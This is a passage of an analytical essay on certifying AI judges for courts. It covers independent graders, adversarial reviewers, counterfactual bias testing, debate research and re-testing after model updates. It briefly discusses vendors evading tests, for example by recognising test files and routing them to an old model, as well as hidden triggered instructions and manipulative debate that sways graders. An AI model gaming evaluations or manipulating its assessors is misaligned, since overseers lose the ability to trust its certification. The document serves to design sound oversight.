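Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements found that 59 percent did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, as we would expect if auditors wanted their clients to pass. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

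The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The audits were also easier to check than any test of an AI judge will be. A second technician can measure the same chimney and find out whether the first one lied, but a second panel that disagrees with the first about Ruiz's van may just hold a different view of the law. The auditors' question was also simple enough that anyone who filed a false report knew it was false, while a captured grader could persuade herself that she found the program's opinions convincing.

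A European case suggests that an outside assessor isn't enough if the maker chooses and pays it. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, assessed the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. In 2010, French authorities found that the maker had been using cheap industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's highest court recorded that the certifier had made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and had never inspected the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The court held that EU law imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits or to inspect records or devices unless there was evidence of a problem.

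The manufacturer deceived the inspectors, and the case doesn't prove that the fee made them less curious. But an assessor that depends on a client has little reason to look for evidence that would require a closer inspection. If the Commission ever requires outside assessment of court tools under the usual arrangement, the provider would also choose and pay its assessor.

### Insulating the graders

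Gujarat's package carries over to certification fairly directly. Developers and courts would pay into a central fund, which would pay every certifying body the same amount per test. A lottery would decide which body tests which program. In the earlier example, the chance of being rehired made a pass worth $30,000 to the certifying firm. A lottery would remove that incentive, because the developer would not choose who runs the next test.

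The fund also depends on whoever finances it. If it is financed by a fee on each program tested, the certifying bodies as a group earn more when more developers apply, and a reputation for strictness might discourage applications. If it is financed from the state budget, a legislature can underfund it. A compromise would be a fee on all court filings, set by statute for several years, that doesn't change with any verdict.

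Random assignment also needs enough certifying bodies to choose from. With only two, a developer has an even chance of getting the one it prefers, and might withdraw and reapply if it gets the other. The fund should therefore publish every withdrawal and assign the reapplication to the same body.

Back-checks need adapting because grading an AI judge involves no physical measurement, like a chimney's emissions, that can be repeated. The fund could have a second set of graders mark a fifth of the cases without seeing the first marks. In the 83-case design, that means 17 cases with three new marks each. If graders agree about as much as assumed earlier, the difference between the two groups' win rates would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so a single test would reveal only gross favouritism. Pooling ten tests by the same certifying body reduces the margin to about 5 points, so the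 fund would need to keep each body's record for years. It could also add a few opinions with planted errors to every packet. If a body's graders keep missing them, they are careless or lenient, and either is a reason to drop the body.

Cooling-off periods deal with rewards that a vendor gives a grader after the test. A grader might agree not to take money from any developer of legal AI for three years after a test, and not to grade a program if she has worked for its maker in the previous three. A shorter period makes it easier for a vendor to promise a reward and wait, while a longer one means fewer good graders will agree to it, especially retired judges who earn their living as arbitrators. Organisers could pay graders for the waiting time, which would make the test more expensive but keep more good graders willing to take part.

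Published dissents would help outsiders notice capture. If three of eleven graders think the program's rulings against tenants misread a statute, their reasons should appear in full beside the certificate. A certifying body that wanted to please a client could then no longer hide the objection in an average score. But if the dissenters are named, the developer, or a court that wanted the program, would know whom to leave off the next panel. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the reasons at once under code numbers and releasing the names only after some years, when the graders' cooling-off periods have ended.

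Competition between developers would also help. Volokh suggests that governments encourage several rival programs through grants or antitrust enforcement, so that a court can have programs of different designs vote on the same question and can fall back on another if hackers break one. A court with a second certified program could also accept the first one failing its test, because it would still have a program to use.

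### A testing environment that the courts run

Evaluators also need access to the companies' models, which rules on money don't provide. Ho and Martin propose that the judiciary run its own testing environment, which they call a playground. The judiciary would operate the interface, control the accounts and reach the models through centrally negotiated contracts. It would keep records of every evaluation, including which model and version gave each result. Judges could put the same question to several models, inspect their sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with conventional research or with outcomes they already knew.

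They propose that the contracts bar vendors from keeping what judges type or training models on it. Otherwise a firm with a case before a judge could study her past questions and revise its arguments. The contracts should also limit a vendor's ability to tell judicial users from other customers, which is the remedy for phantom cars. Vendors should also have to give notice of security incidents and important changes to the model.

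The cost appears modest. Stanford built a similar system by lightly modifying free software. It needs one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 students and staff. South Korea's Supreme Court went further and spent more than $7 million developing its own model, trained on court data. Ho and Martin think American courts lack the technical capacity to do the same, and that they would end up with weaker models than the leading companies sell.

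The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) built a practice environment with the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells AI tools to courts. NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025) describes it as a private cloud system open only to judges and court staff. The institute's involvement doesn't mean that the sandbox favours Thomson Reuters products, and NCSC's *AI sandbox* states that its tool is based on ChatGPT. Staff can use the sandbox to learn how such systems behave in general, but a grader could not use it to compare Learned Hand with a rival unless both companies agreed to take part.

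Vendors have little reason to give testers full access unless a sale depends on it, so courts could make that access a condition of purchase. A single court with a $10,000 pilot can demand very little. Ho and Martin recommend that courts buy together for more bargaining power, though they concede that even the whole judiciary's spending might look small beside that of a mid-sized company with engineers.

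The playground proposal aims to help judges learn and make policy, and doesn't suggest using the playground to certify an AI judge. If it were used that way, evaluators would be independent of vendors but still inside the judiciary, which wants its backlog cleared. A certification panel could use the playground's technical system while answering to the separate fund. The panel would hold its own accounts and records, and courts hoping to buy the program would see the scores only after the panel had finished.

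### Elected panels and eighteen-year terms

Volokh accepts that choosing an AI judge for the highest courts might remain a political process, as choosing a human one is, because judges on those courts develop the law and their legal philosophy affects the result. Elected leaders might serve as the evaluators. Voters might instead elect experts, who would run on their judicial philosophies and then mark the opinions, much as voters sometimes elect delegates to revise a state constitution. Politicians might also question a program after it passed the evaluation, and advocacy groups could "interview" it and tell voters what they thought of its answers.

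Electing the panel would conflict with independence as defined here, although it would give graders a mandate that retired judges lack and make the choice between legal philosophies public. If an elected grader can stand again, voters and anyone who finances her opponent can punish her for a mark. Landlords' associations, trial lawyers and AI companies would all have reasons to contribute. Limiting graders to a single term would remove the threat of losing the next election, but they would still be indebted to the donors who funded their first. Candidates would also tell voters how they expected to mark, which comes close to deciding marks before reading the work.

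Volokh also sees a risk in a panel that changes with every election. He would replace AI judges every three years, and he doesn't want a supreme court's philosophy to swing that often, perhaps after a public overreaction to terrorism or street crime. He therefore proposes that panel members serve staggered eighteen-year terms and run a new Henry Test every three years. He takes the eighteen-year term from proposals for US Supreme Court justices and says any length would do, as long as it balances long-term changes in attitude against passing moods.

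The proposal doesn't fix the size of the panel. With nine members, one seat would fall vacant every two years. A president who served two full terms would fill four seats, and a party would have to control appointments for at least eight years, from the first vacancy to the fifth, to choose a majority. The test would be held every three years, with only one or two new graders each time. Graders would serve a single term, so no government could reward them with reappointment.

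How much a single vacancy matters depends on the voting rule. If the panel votes by majority and has been splitting five to four, one appointment can change which program wins. The effect is smaller if the panel averages its members' marks. Replacing a grader who prefers the program's opinions in 60 percent of cases with one who prefers them in 30 percent moves a nine-member panel's average by about 3 percentage points. That could change the result of a close contest, but not a clear one.

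Long terms create other problems. An appointee might resign early so that a friendly government can choose her successor, unless the successor serves only the rest of her term. A grader who joined the panel at 60 would still be marking at 77, using an understanding of the law that she formed decades earlier. For eighteen years, vendors would know who the nine most important people in their market were, and could fund the conferences they attend and hire their former clerks. The panel's cooling-off rule would need to last for life.

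Politicians would also gain power over the courts faster than they do now. Los Angeles has nearly 600 judicial officers. If they served 20 years on average, about 90 posts would change hands in three years. If one program heard all their cases, a panel with a new majority could change the approach to all of them in a single test.

For a supreme court, where Volokh intended them, long terms may be worth these risks, because someone has to choose between legal philosophies and a panel whose membership changes slowly does it less abruptly. There is less reason to have a standing panel for small contract claims and evictions. Organisers could keep a large pool of qualified graders and draw thirty by lot shortly before each test. Vendors wouldn't know in advance which graders to cultivate, and a governor couldn't pack a panel that exists for only a month. A governor could still try to pack the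 pool, so several bodies with different interests, including tenants' and landlords' groups, should each nominate part of it. The lottery sacrifices continuity, since two successive panels might prefer different programs even if neither the law nor the cases had changed.

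## Reviewers appointed to find fault

Competent and independent graders can still miss a fault that nobody has asked them to look for. An adversarial reviewer is a person assigned to find what is wrong with the program. She has no vote on whether it passes.

A neutral grader reads the van opinions with an open mind and reports whether they persuade her. A reviewer appointed to attack an opinion may ignore everything good about it, as a lawyer leaves the other side to make its own best points. The reviewer's criticism is therefore useful only if somebody else weighs it.

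An appeal also challenges a ruling, but only after a real person has lost, suspects a mistake and can afford to pursue it, and the higher court can reverse only that one ruling. A reviewer can't reverse anything, but works before certification and looks for patterns that no single litigant could see. If a program gives slightly less weight to Black witnesses, a tenant can't discover this from her own case.

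### Counsel, testers and outside groups

Counsel reads each opinion before the panel votes and writes the strongest attack on it she can. In the van dispute, she would quote the email that the elegant opinion for Halden left out, so the graders would not have to notice the omission themselves. She should attack the human opinions as well as the program's, at the same length and without knowing who wrote them. Otherwise the graders would learn which opinion was the program's and grade it under harsher conditions.

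Counsel would have to write 166 attacks, because each of the 83 cases in the design has one human and one machine opinion. Three graders who read the same attack will also tend to notice the same faults, which makes their marks less independent. If the correlation between their marks rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the organisers would need about 103 cases instead of 83 to be equally sure of the result.

Testers change a legally irrelevant detail in a case file, such as the order of the exhibits, and run the program again to see whether the ruling changes. Graders who read only one of the program's opinions per case can't find this kind of fault. Volokh worries that a program might come to rely on words that happened to go with success in past cases, and that litigants who found out would put those words in their briefs. He accepts that human judges have similar weaknesses, and that a party can hire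 a lawyer the judge likes. But he expects such errors to have modest effects, whereas litigants who find a flaw in a program can exploit it in every case the program hears.

Outside groups, such as a tenants' union or a civil-rights organisation, choose their own questions. Volokh points out that a group that suspects bias could check for itself, without having to persuade the government to run the right test. Official testers are more likely to look only for the faults their employer thought of.

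### Changing only the witness

The best-defined job for testers is Volokh's paired test, which uses two copies of a case that differ only in a witness's race or sex. In an invented eviction case, a tenant says she withheld rent because the heating failed for three weeks. Her neighbour confirms it, and the landlord's agent swears that the heating worked. One copy describes the neighbour as a white man and the other as a Black man. The program decides both copies, and the first must be cleared from its memory before it receives the second.

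*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives a formal version of the requirement, which it takes from earlier work by Kusner and colleagues:

Pr(Ŷ_a = o | Z = z, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_a′ = o | Z = z, A = a)

In the equation, o is a possible ruling, z is the rest of the file, a is the witness's race as the file first gives it, and a′ is the race the testers substitute. Ŷ_a and Ŷ_a′ are the program's rulings with a and with a′. The equation requires each ruling to be as likely with a as with a′. The two opinions don't need identical wording, since names and pronouns will differ, but they should treat the witness alike. If both opinions find for the tenant but only one calls the neighbour's account confused, testers should record a difference.

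A single changed ruling proves little, because language models can give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on Chinese criminal cases, changing one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court. At the setting meant to minimise randomness, the average model changed its sentence in more than 15 percent of documents. They call this inconsistency, and speak of bias only when the changes lean in one direction.

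Testers can separate the two by also submitting each file twice with nothing changed. These are invented results for three programs, each tested on 400 pairs:

| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ruling in both versions | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| Tenant wins only with the white neighbour | 42 | 31 | 31 |
| Tenant wins only with the Black neighbour | 18 | 29 | 29 |
| Ruling changes when the file does not | 60 | 60 | 6 |

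Program A is biased. If race made no difference, its 60 changed rulings would split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 42 to 18 would occur only about three times in a thousand. Tenants with a Black witness win 6 percentage points less often, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Program B shows no sign of racial bias, but it should fail because 15 percent of its rulings depend on luck. The problem with Program C is the easiest to miss because its changes nearly cancel out. Changing the witness's race still alters ten times as many rulings as resubmitting the same file does. The program may favour white witnesses in some kinds of case and Black witnesses in others.

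Volokh would ask the program to explain any difference, and have its developers correct it if the explanation did not persuade the evaluators. That is a weak safeguard when the program qualified by being persuasive. It would be safer to write down beforehand which differences have a legal reason. Hu and colleagues did something like this when they left bribery cases out of their test of defendants' occupations, because a bribe-taker's job can matter in law. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) makes the expected fairness threshold part of each test case, which stops anyone from adjusting the standard after seeing the results.

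As a threshold, Volokh asks only that the program be at least as fair as human judges. That may be a low standard, since sympathy for a defendant swayed the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment. A fixed limit would be stricter. Program A would fail a limit of 2 points, because even the low end of its range is slightly above 2. Testers would need about 1,440 pairs to show that a fair program as erratic as Program B was within the limit, but about 190 for a fair program that changed only 2 percent of its rulings. Even 1,440 pairs would be feasible, because testers only have to record who won.

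Testers who check many traits will also find some apparent bias by chance. If they check 20 traits at the usual 5 percent level, a perfectly fair program has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one test. To account for this, Hu and colleagues checked whether each model had more significant results than chance would produce, and 14 of 15 did. Certifiers could instead repeat any failed test on new files.

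*LLMs on Trial* also found that the models whose sentences came closest to real ones tended to be more biased. Their biases often matched those researchers had found in Chinese courts, such as longer sentences for defendants registered as rural residents. This is awkward for certifiers, because a program that imitates judges well may also imitate their prejudices. The more erratic models showed fewer significant biases, perhaps because randomness hid them. But most of the models were small or medium-sized and not built for step-by-step reasoning, and no court would have certified any of them, because their sentences missed the real ones by more than five years on average.

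### Do critics find real faults?

Anyone can check the results of paired tests by running the program again. Counsel's attacks are harder to check, and the argument for them assumes that critics find real faults, that graders can tell those faults from merely clever objections, and that critics have a reason to look for them.

Recent experiments with AI models partly support the claim that critics find real faults. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming or logic problems and a critic said whether it agreed with each solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did significantly better than when it heard only the solver defending its own work. Its rate of accepting wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and it rejected right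 ones about as often.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and once it had spoken, the judge checked the work less and summarised the objection as if it were testimony instead of testing it. Organisers could guard against this by choosing counsel who find more planted errors than the graders do, and by requiring every attack to cite the page of the file that proves it. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are few. A computer could also check the answers in those pairings, but it can't check a ruling on material delay.

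Elasky and colleagues also found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit and letting both sides reply added no measurable benefit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studied models learning from an AI judge's marks, found that extra turns helped more when the judge was weaker. If the same is true of people, lawyers on a panel might need only the critique, while lay graders might benefit from a short reply to it.

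### Can graders tell real faults from clever ones?

Researchers have studied this mostly through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less expert judge picks one. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found little or no consistent benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A certification panel is closer to the second case, because the graders have the whole file. But a grader on her sixtieth opinion may not reread every email, and a lay grader can't tell whether a precedent means what the opinion claims.

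Later experiments with people have been more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. After a debate between two AI advisers, the share of correct judgments rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. After a conversation with a single AI adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. When the single adviser argued against people who had started out right, about half of them ended up wrong. The advantage of debate over the single adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, but under 5 points among sceptics, a difference that could have been chance.

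*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used obscure scientific and technological subjects and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, only a little better than a coin toss, while a single adviser again gave no gain. When several people's judgments were combined by a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further, which is another reason to collect marks before graders talk.

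Machine graders did not benefit reliably from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 fell from 72 to 48 percent. Organisers who use a machine grader should therefore test it with and without counsel's attacks before including them in a real evaluation.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on graders. In the study, 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style of argument, which moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. That is more than debate gained in the COVID-19 experiment. Only 30 percent of participants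 could identify the manipulative side. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI model, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

If counsel attacks every opinion, her rhetoric should not systematically favour the program or the judges, but it can still make a sound opinion look as bad as a faulty one. Liu and colleagues found that participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Those participants may simply have been more careful readers, but requiring graders to name the document that convinced them would take little effort and might help. Participants were also right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. An attack that always follows the opinion might therefore carry too little weight, so organisers could put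 it first for half the graders.

### Sincere critics and assigned ones

Counsel who must attack all eleven van opinions, including those she agrees with, is playing devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this role with real disagreement in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and learned that two others also favoured a low figure. In some groups a third person argued for a high one. Her arguments were always the same, but participants believed either that she meant them or that the experimenter had asked her to make them. Nemeth found that the assigned critic mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, whereas honest dissent did more to make them think again. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate,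 and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that having a member who really disagreed reduced this tendency more than giving someone the role of critic did. Assigned criticism still has some value. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro used 25 groups to compare it with dialectical inquiry, in which a group weighs a plan against a rival plan. Devil's advocates led to better-quality assumptions but slower planning.

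These studies involved groups deciding together, and measured how people thought, searched or planned. Graders who mark alone and read an unsigned attack may care less whether its author believes it. Organisers could still get sincere attacks by asking a pool of lawyers to decide each dispute before seeing any opinions, then giving each lawyer the opinions that reached the opposite result from hers. Each lawyer should also be free to report that she found no serious fault, much as the critics in the programming experiments could agree with the solution. But a lawyer who would have ruled for Ruiz will not see the opinions for Ruiz, so someone else has to check those for misdescribed precedents.

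Even sincere counsel may not work hard. On a flat fee, she could write 166 competent but forgettable attacks. A bonus for each fault that a second lawyer confirms would give her a reason to read closely, and a deduction for each false alarm would discourage her from padding the list. The fund that pays the graders could also pay the bonus. Testers' motives matter less, because even a rival company's finding is good evidence if a neutral technician can reproduce it.

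### Who may run the program

Outside groups need access to the program to find its faults, but litigants could use the same access to test their arguments. Volokh cites mock juries, which wealthy litigants already hire for this purpose, as a precedent. Mock juries are expensive, so a party might run only a few, but it could try thousands of versions of a case on a public AI judge.

The risk depends on how erratic the program is. If each harmless rewording of a losing case had a 5 percent chance of changing the result, a litigant who tried 60 versions would have a 95 percent chance of finding one that won. If the chance were one in a thousand, trying 60 versions would succeed about 6 percent of the time, and trying 1,000 would succeed 63 percent of the time. But in real cases, rewording may never change the result when the case is clear, and the opponent's reply may cancel the effect of a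 rewording that would otherwise have won. In eviction cases, though, most tenants have no lawyer, so there may be no effective reply.

A litigant who finds such a flaw also has a reason to keep it quiet. A landlord with 2,000 eviction cases a year who used it to win another 5 percent of them, at $3,000 each, would gain $300,000 a year. A $20,000 reward for reporting the flaw wouldn't persuade him to give that up.

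Testers would need to run the program even if its code were published. Volokh compares the problem to checking casino slot machines for back doors, but he expects successful AI judges to rely on machine learning, which people can't easily read. Testers may also never find the rare cue that triggers a deliberately hidden instruction, so official inspectors would need the developer's records as well.

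| Access | What critics can find | What litigants can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone can run the current version | Faults no official thought of, in time to stop them | Rehearse a live case thousands of times |
| Licensed: approved groups get limited, recorded use | Faults that approved groups look for | Rehearse only through a group that breaks the rules |
| Delayed: anyone can run a version the court has retired | The same faults, but after people have lost cases because of them | Rehearse against the new version if it shares the old flaws |

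Open access also helps people without money. Ruiz could learn for free that she would probably lose, and settle. But she would try her case once or twice, while a large company could pay engineers to search for the version of its case that wins.

Delayed access helps with redress. If a group proves that a retired program was biased, the people the program harmed have grounds to reopen their cases. But delayed access is a poor way to protect tenants facing eviction now.

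Licensed access seems the best choice while the program is in use, provided the court can't choose its own critics. The independent fund could grant licences under published criteria and refuse only for stated reasons. A harder problem is that the groups with the most reason to look for bias often have live cases before the program. A tenants' union might have several every week.

Limits on use can help, because a paired test for bias uses two versions each of many files, while rehearsing a case uses many versions of one file. A cap of ten versions per file would not affect the paired test, but it would cut the rehearsing litigant's chance from 95 to 40 percent with the erratic program, and to about 1 percent with the steadier one. A litigant could disguise one file as several, so the fund should also compare the recorded runs with briefs filed later.

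A licensee that finds a serious fault should report it to the fund at once, and be free to publish it after a fixed time, say 60 days, whether or not the developer has repaired it. Until then the court should send the affected type of case to human judges. The repaired program is a new version that the panel has never marked.

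## Testing again when the program changes

A repair to an AI judge may remove a bias against Black witnesses but also make its contract rulings worse, and nobody will know until somebody tests the new version.

A court may not learn that its AI judge has changed. Suppose a panel certifies a program to decide contract claims, and the vendor later replaces the language model inside it with a newer one. The court's staff still see the same screen and upload files in the same way. The old version would have found for Ruiz, because Halden knew about the wedding, but the new one finds for Halden. It may be a better judge than the old one, but nobody has compared it with a human judge. A court with 20,000 cases a year would issue nearly 1,700 rulings from the untested program in the first month.

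A program may also change without the vendor choosing to change it. Learned Hand, the drafting tool being tested in Los Angeles, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters. Unless the vendor's contracts prevent it, a supplier can change a product built this way by updating its model.

### What the certificate covers

The narrowest certificate would cover only the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a text. But the same weights can produce very different judges. An instruction to apply contract terms strictly could reverse the van ruling, and so could a legal database that lacks the leading case. The widest certificate would cover the whole service, so even a cosmetic change to the login page would void it.

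A workable certificate would list everything that can alter a ruling: the weights, the instructions, the legal database and the software that searches it, the settings for length and randomness, and any filters on what the program may write. It should also name any other program that supplies material to the AI judge. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows why with an invented example. A hospital uses one program to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update from its maker makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. The second program may now miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it, because the scores no longer mean what they did when its maker tested it. A court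 would have the same problem if it updated the software that summarises tenants' handwritten answers for the AI judge.

If the court holds the weights, it can use a digital fingerprint, like the one for the case bank, to check whether they have changed. Suppliers often keep the weights on their own computers. In that case, the court could submit the same 200 old files every week and count the rulings that differ from those on certification day. An unchanged program that varies 2 percent of its rulings by chance would differ on about four files, while a new model that ruled differently in 9 percent of cases would differ on about 18. The court should mix these files in with live ones, because a supplier that recognised them could send them to the old model.

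### Three kinds of change

The program can get a new model or new instructions and sources, or the law can change around a program that stays the same.

| Change | Example | Usual response | When notice is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The vendor switches to a newer release, retrains the old one, or compresses it to run more cheaply | Full test before use | Never |
| New instructions or sources | The vendor rewrites the instruction on how to treat the parties' emails, or changes the legal database | Partial test before use | It corrects a spelling mistake, or adds last week's appeal decisions |
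| New law | A statute makes any delay of more than seven days material | Partial test on the affected cases, which human judges decide in the meantime | The legislature raises a filing fee |

A full test is the blind contest with human judges. A partial test can take much less work, because no human judge has to write anything. Testers run the certified version and the changed version on, say, 1,000 old files. If a new instruction changes 40 rulings, graders read those 40 pairs of opinions without knowing which version wrote which, and choose the more persuasive opinion in each pair. With three graders per pair, that is 120 marks instead of 249. Testers should also sample some pairs with the same result, since the reasoning may have got worse.

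Counting the changed rulings also protects against a vendor that describes a large change as a small one. The organisers could require a full test whenever more than 5 percent of rulings change, whatever the vendor calls the update.

A partial test cannot find faults that both versions share, and it can miss a slow decline. If each of six updates lowered a program's win rate against human judges by two points, the rate would fall from 50 percent to 38, below the 40 percent that the full test is designed to exclude, though no single drop would look alarming. The organisers should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the full test, and the vendor should have to keep that version running.

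It is hard to test a program on a new law because there are no past cases decided under it. Under the invented statute, Ruiz would win easily because Halden was eight days late, but a program might have the statute in its database and still follow the many older opinions in its training data. The organisers would have to write the test cases themselves, and the graders would still be learning the statute. It is better for human judges to hear the first disputes under a new law, partly because the panel can then compare the program's opinions with theirs.

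### Volokh's three-year rerun

Volokh set the interval between Henry Tests at three years because people tended to buy a new computer, and Microsoft to release a new Windows, about that often. In 2026 the leading developers release new models every few months, sometimes more often. This year's studies of machine graders and debate used GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, all from one company. If three suppliers each released a model every four months, 27 would appear between Henry Tests.

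A court could not fully test each new model. The housing court that needed 15 months to collect 30 undecided retaliation cases would still be collecting them when the next few models came out. But a court can freeze the certified version until the next scheduled test. As long as that version still matches human judges, the court loses only the improvements a newer model might have brought. The vendor would need a contract that lets it run the old model for three years, because suppliers retire models. Security repairs can't wait, so the vendor should make them first and take the partial test afterwards.

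A scheduled test also catches problems that arise when nobody has changed the program. Cheap hearings may bring in disputes that used to settle, until the cases no longer resemble those the panel saw. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, two legal scholars whom Volokh cites, worry that AI judges might stay the same through events that would change a human judge's mind. Volokh answers that the evaluators can respond by choosing a different program. A court therefore needs scheduled tests as well as tests triggered by a change to the program.

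### The European and American rules

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current user (European Commission, *Article 43*, an online copy that does not yet include a 2026 amendment). *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A system that keeps learning in use needs no new assessment for changes that the provider determined and assessed beforehand.

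It is unclear how this applies to the overnight swap. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which the vendor of a recruitment tool installs a newer model that makes much better or worse predictions. It concludes that the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated. The provider of a court tool carries out its own assessment, so it could list a planned change as broad as "periodic replacement of the underlying model" and argue that this covered the swap. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

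The rule also applies to courts. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with the provider's duties, so a court that extended a contract-claims program to sentencing could become legally responsible for assessing it. But the definition covers only changes to the system, so a new statute that makes an unchanged program wrong would not by itself require a new assessment.

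CERRE also points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a maker need not repeat tests on features that a change doesn't affect. That is sensible for a car, where new headlights don't affect the brakes. But in a language model, a change meant to improve its summaries of evidence could also alter how strictly it reads contracts, so testers have to measure which rulings a change affects.

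In the US, medical device makers can have an outside body, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), review planned changes in advance. A 2022 statute lets a maker ask the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices expects the plan to describe each modification, say how the maker will develop and test it and what result it must reach, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The device must also be safe and effective without the changes, so a maker can't win approval by promising to fix a fault later.

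An AI judge's vendor could submit a similar plan to the certifying panel to cover the appeal decisions it adds each week. After each addition, the vendor would rerun the 200 standard files, and if more than ten rulings changed, it would withdraw the addition and tell the court. Such a plan wouldn't work well for a new model, since the vendor can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. Medical devices are also easier to check. The maker of a program that looks for tumours can often compare its answers with biopsies, but an AI judge's vendor would have to rely on graders' marks for anything beyond counting changed rulings.

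### Repeated attempts

A test that rarely passes a bad program can still let one through if vendors take it often enough. Suppose a vendor enters a new version every three months for three years, and every version is inadequate. If each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of the twelve passes is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 percent. If the organisers also test two good programs, each with an 80 percent chance of passing, they should expect to issue 1.6 deserved certificates and 0.6 undeserved ones, which means more than a quarter would be undeserved.

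The 46 percent figure applies if chance affects each version's result independently. Reusing the same cases and graders would lower the figure, because chance would then affect the results in partly the same way, but the vendor could use its earlier marks to adjust the program to those cases. Every full test therefore needs new cases. Four full tests a year at 83 cases each would require 332 cases, each with a new human opinion.

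The organisers could make each attempt harder to pass. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over twelve attempts, they would allow each version a risk of about 0.4 percent, which takes about 160 cases per attempt instead of 83. They could also limit each vendor to one attempt a year and publish every failure. The limit should apply to the underlying model and the company, because otherwise a vendor could enter the same program under a new name.

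Repeated testing is also unfair to good programs. A program that equals the judges and has an 80 percent chance of passing each test has only a 33 percent chance of passing five yearly tests in a row. After a single failure, the organisers should therefore test the program on 83 new cases and count all 166 together. With a combined pass mark of 45 percent, the chance of rejecting a program equal to the judges falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent, on the same assumptions about graders as before. The chance of passing a program with a true win rate of 40 percent rises only from 5 percent to about 7 percent. Letting the vendor start again and keep its better result would raise that chance to nearly 10 percent.

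### When the graders change

Graders' standards can drift between tests, even if the same people sit on each panel. If graders become stricter overall, it does little harm, because they mark down the human opinions in the test along with the program's. A change of taste is more serious, because after several years of reading machine-written rulings, lawyers may come to find that style normal and a human judge's digressions irritating. A program's win rate would then rise even if its rulings had not improved.

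The organisers can check for drift in the graders' taste by slipping in opinions from earlier rounds. Suppose they keep back 60 pairs from the first test, in which the program won 50 percent of the comparisons. Three years later they mix these pairs into the new packets, with three different graders for each pair, and the old program wins 62 percent. The opinions are the same and the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so the graders' taste has probably changed. If the new program wins 55 percent on the new cases, most or all of its lead may come from that change.

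This works only with opinions the organisers never published, and on questions where the law has stayed the same. They would also have to tell outsiders, at the first verdict, how many pairs they were holding back.

Graders can also compare new human opinions with old ones on similar disputes to see whether the human standard has changed. Volokh expects programs to keep improving while average human performance stays about the same. But human performance could fall if judges spend their days approving drafts and get little practice at writing rulings. A program could then pass a later test only because the human judges had got worse.

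### After a failed re-test

If the program fails both rounds, the court should stop using it for the affected cases, which may be a single type, such as retaliation claims.

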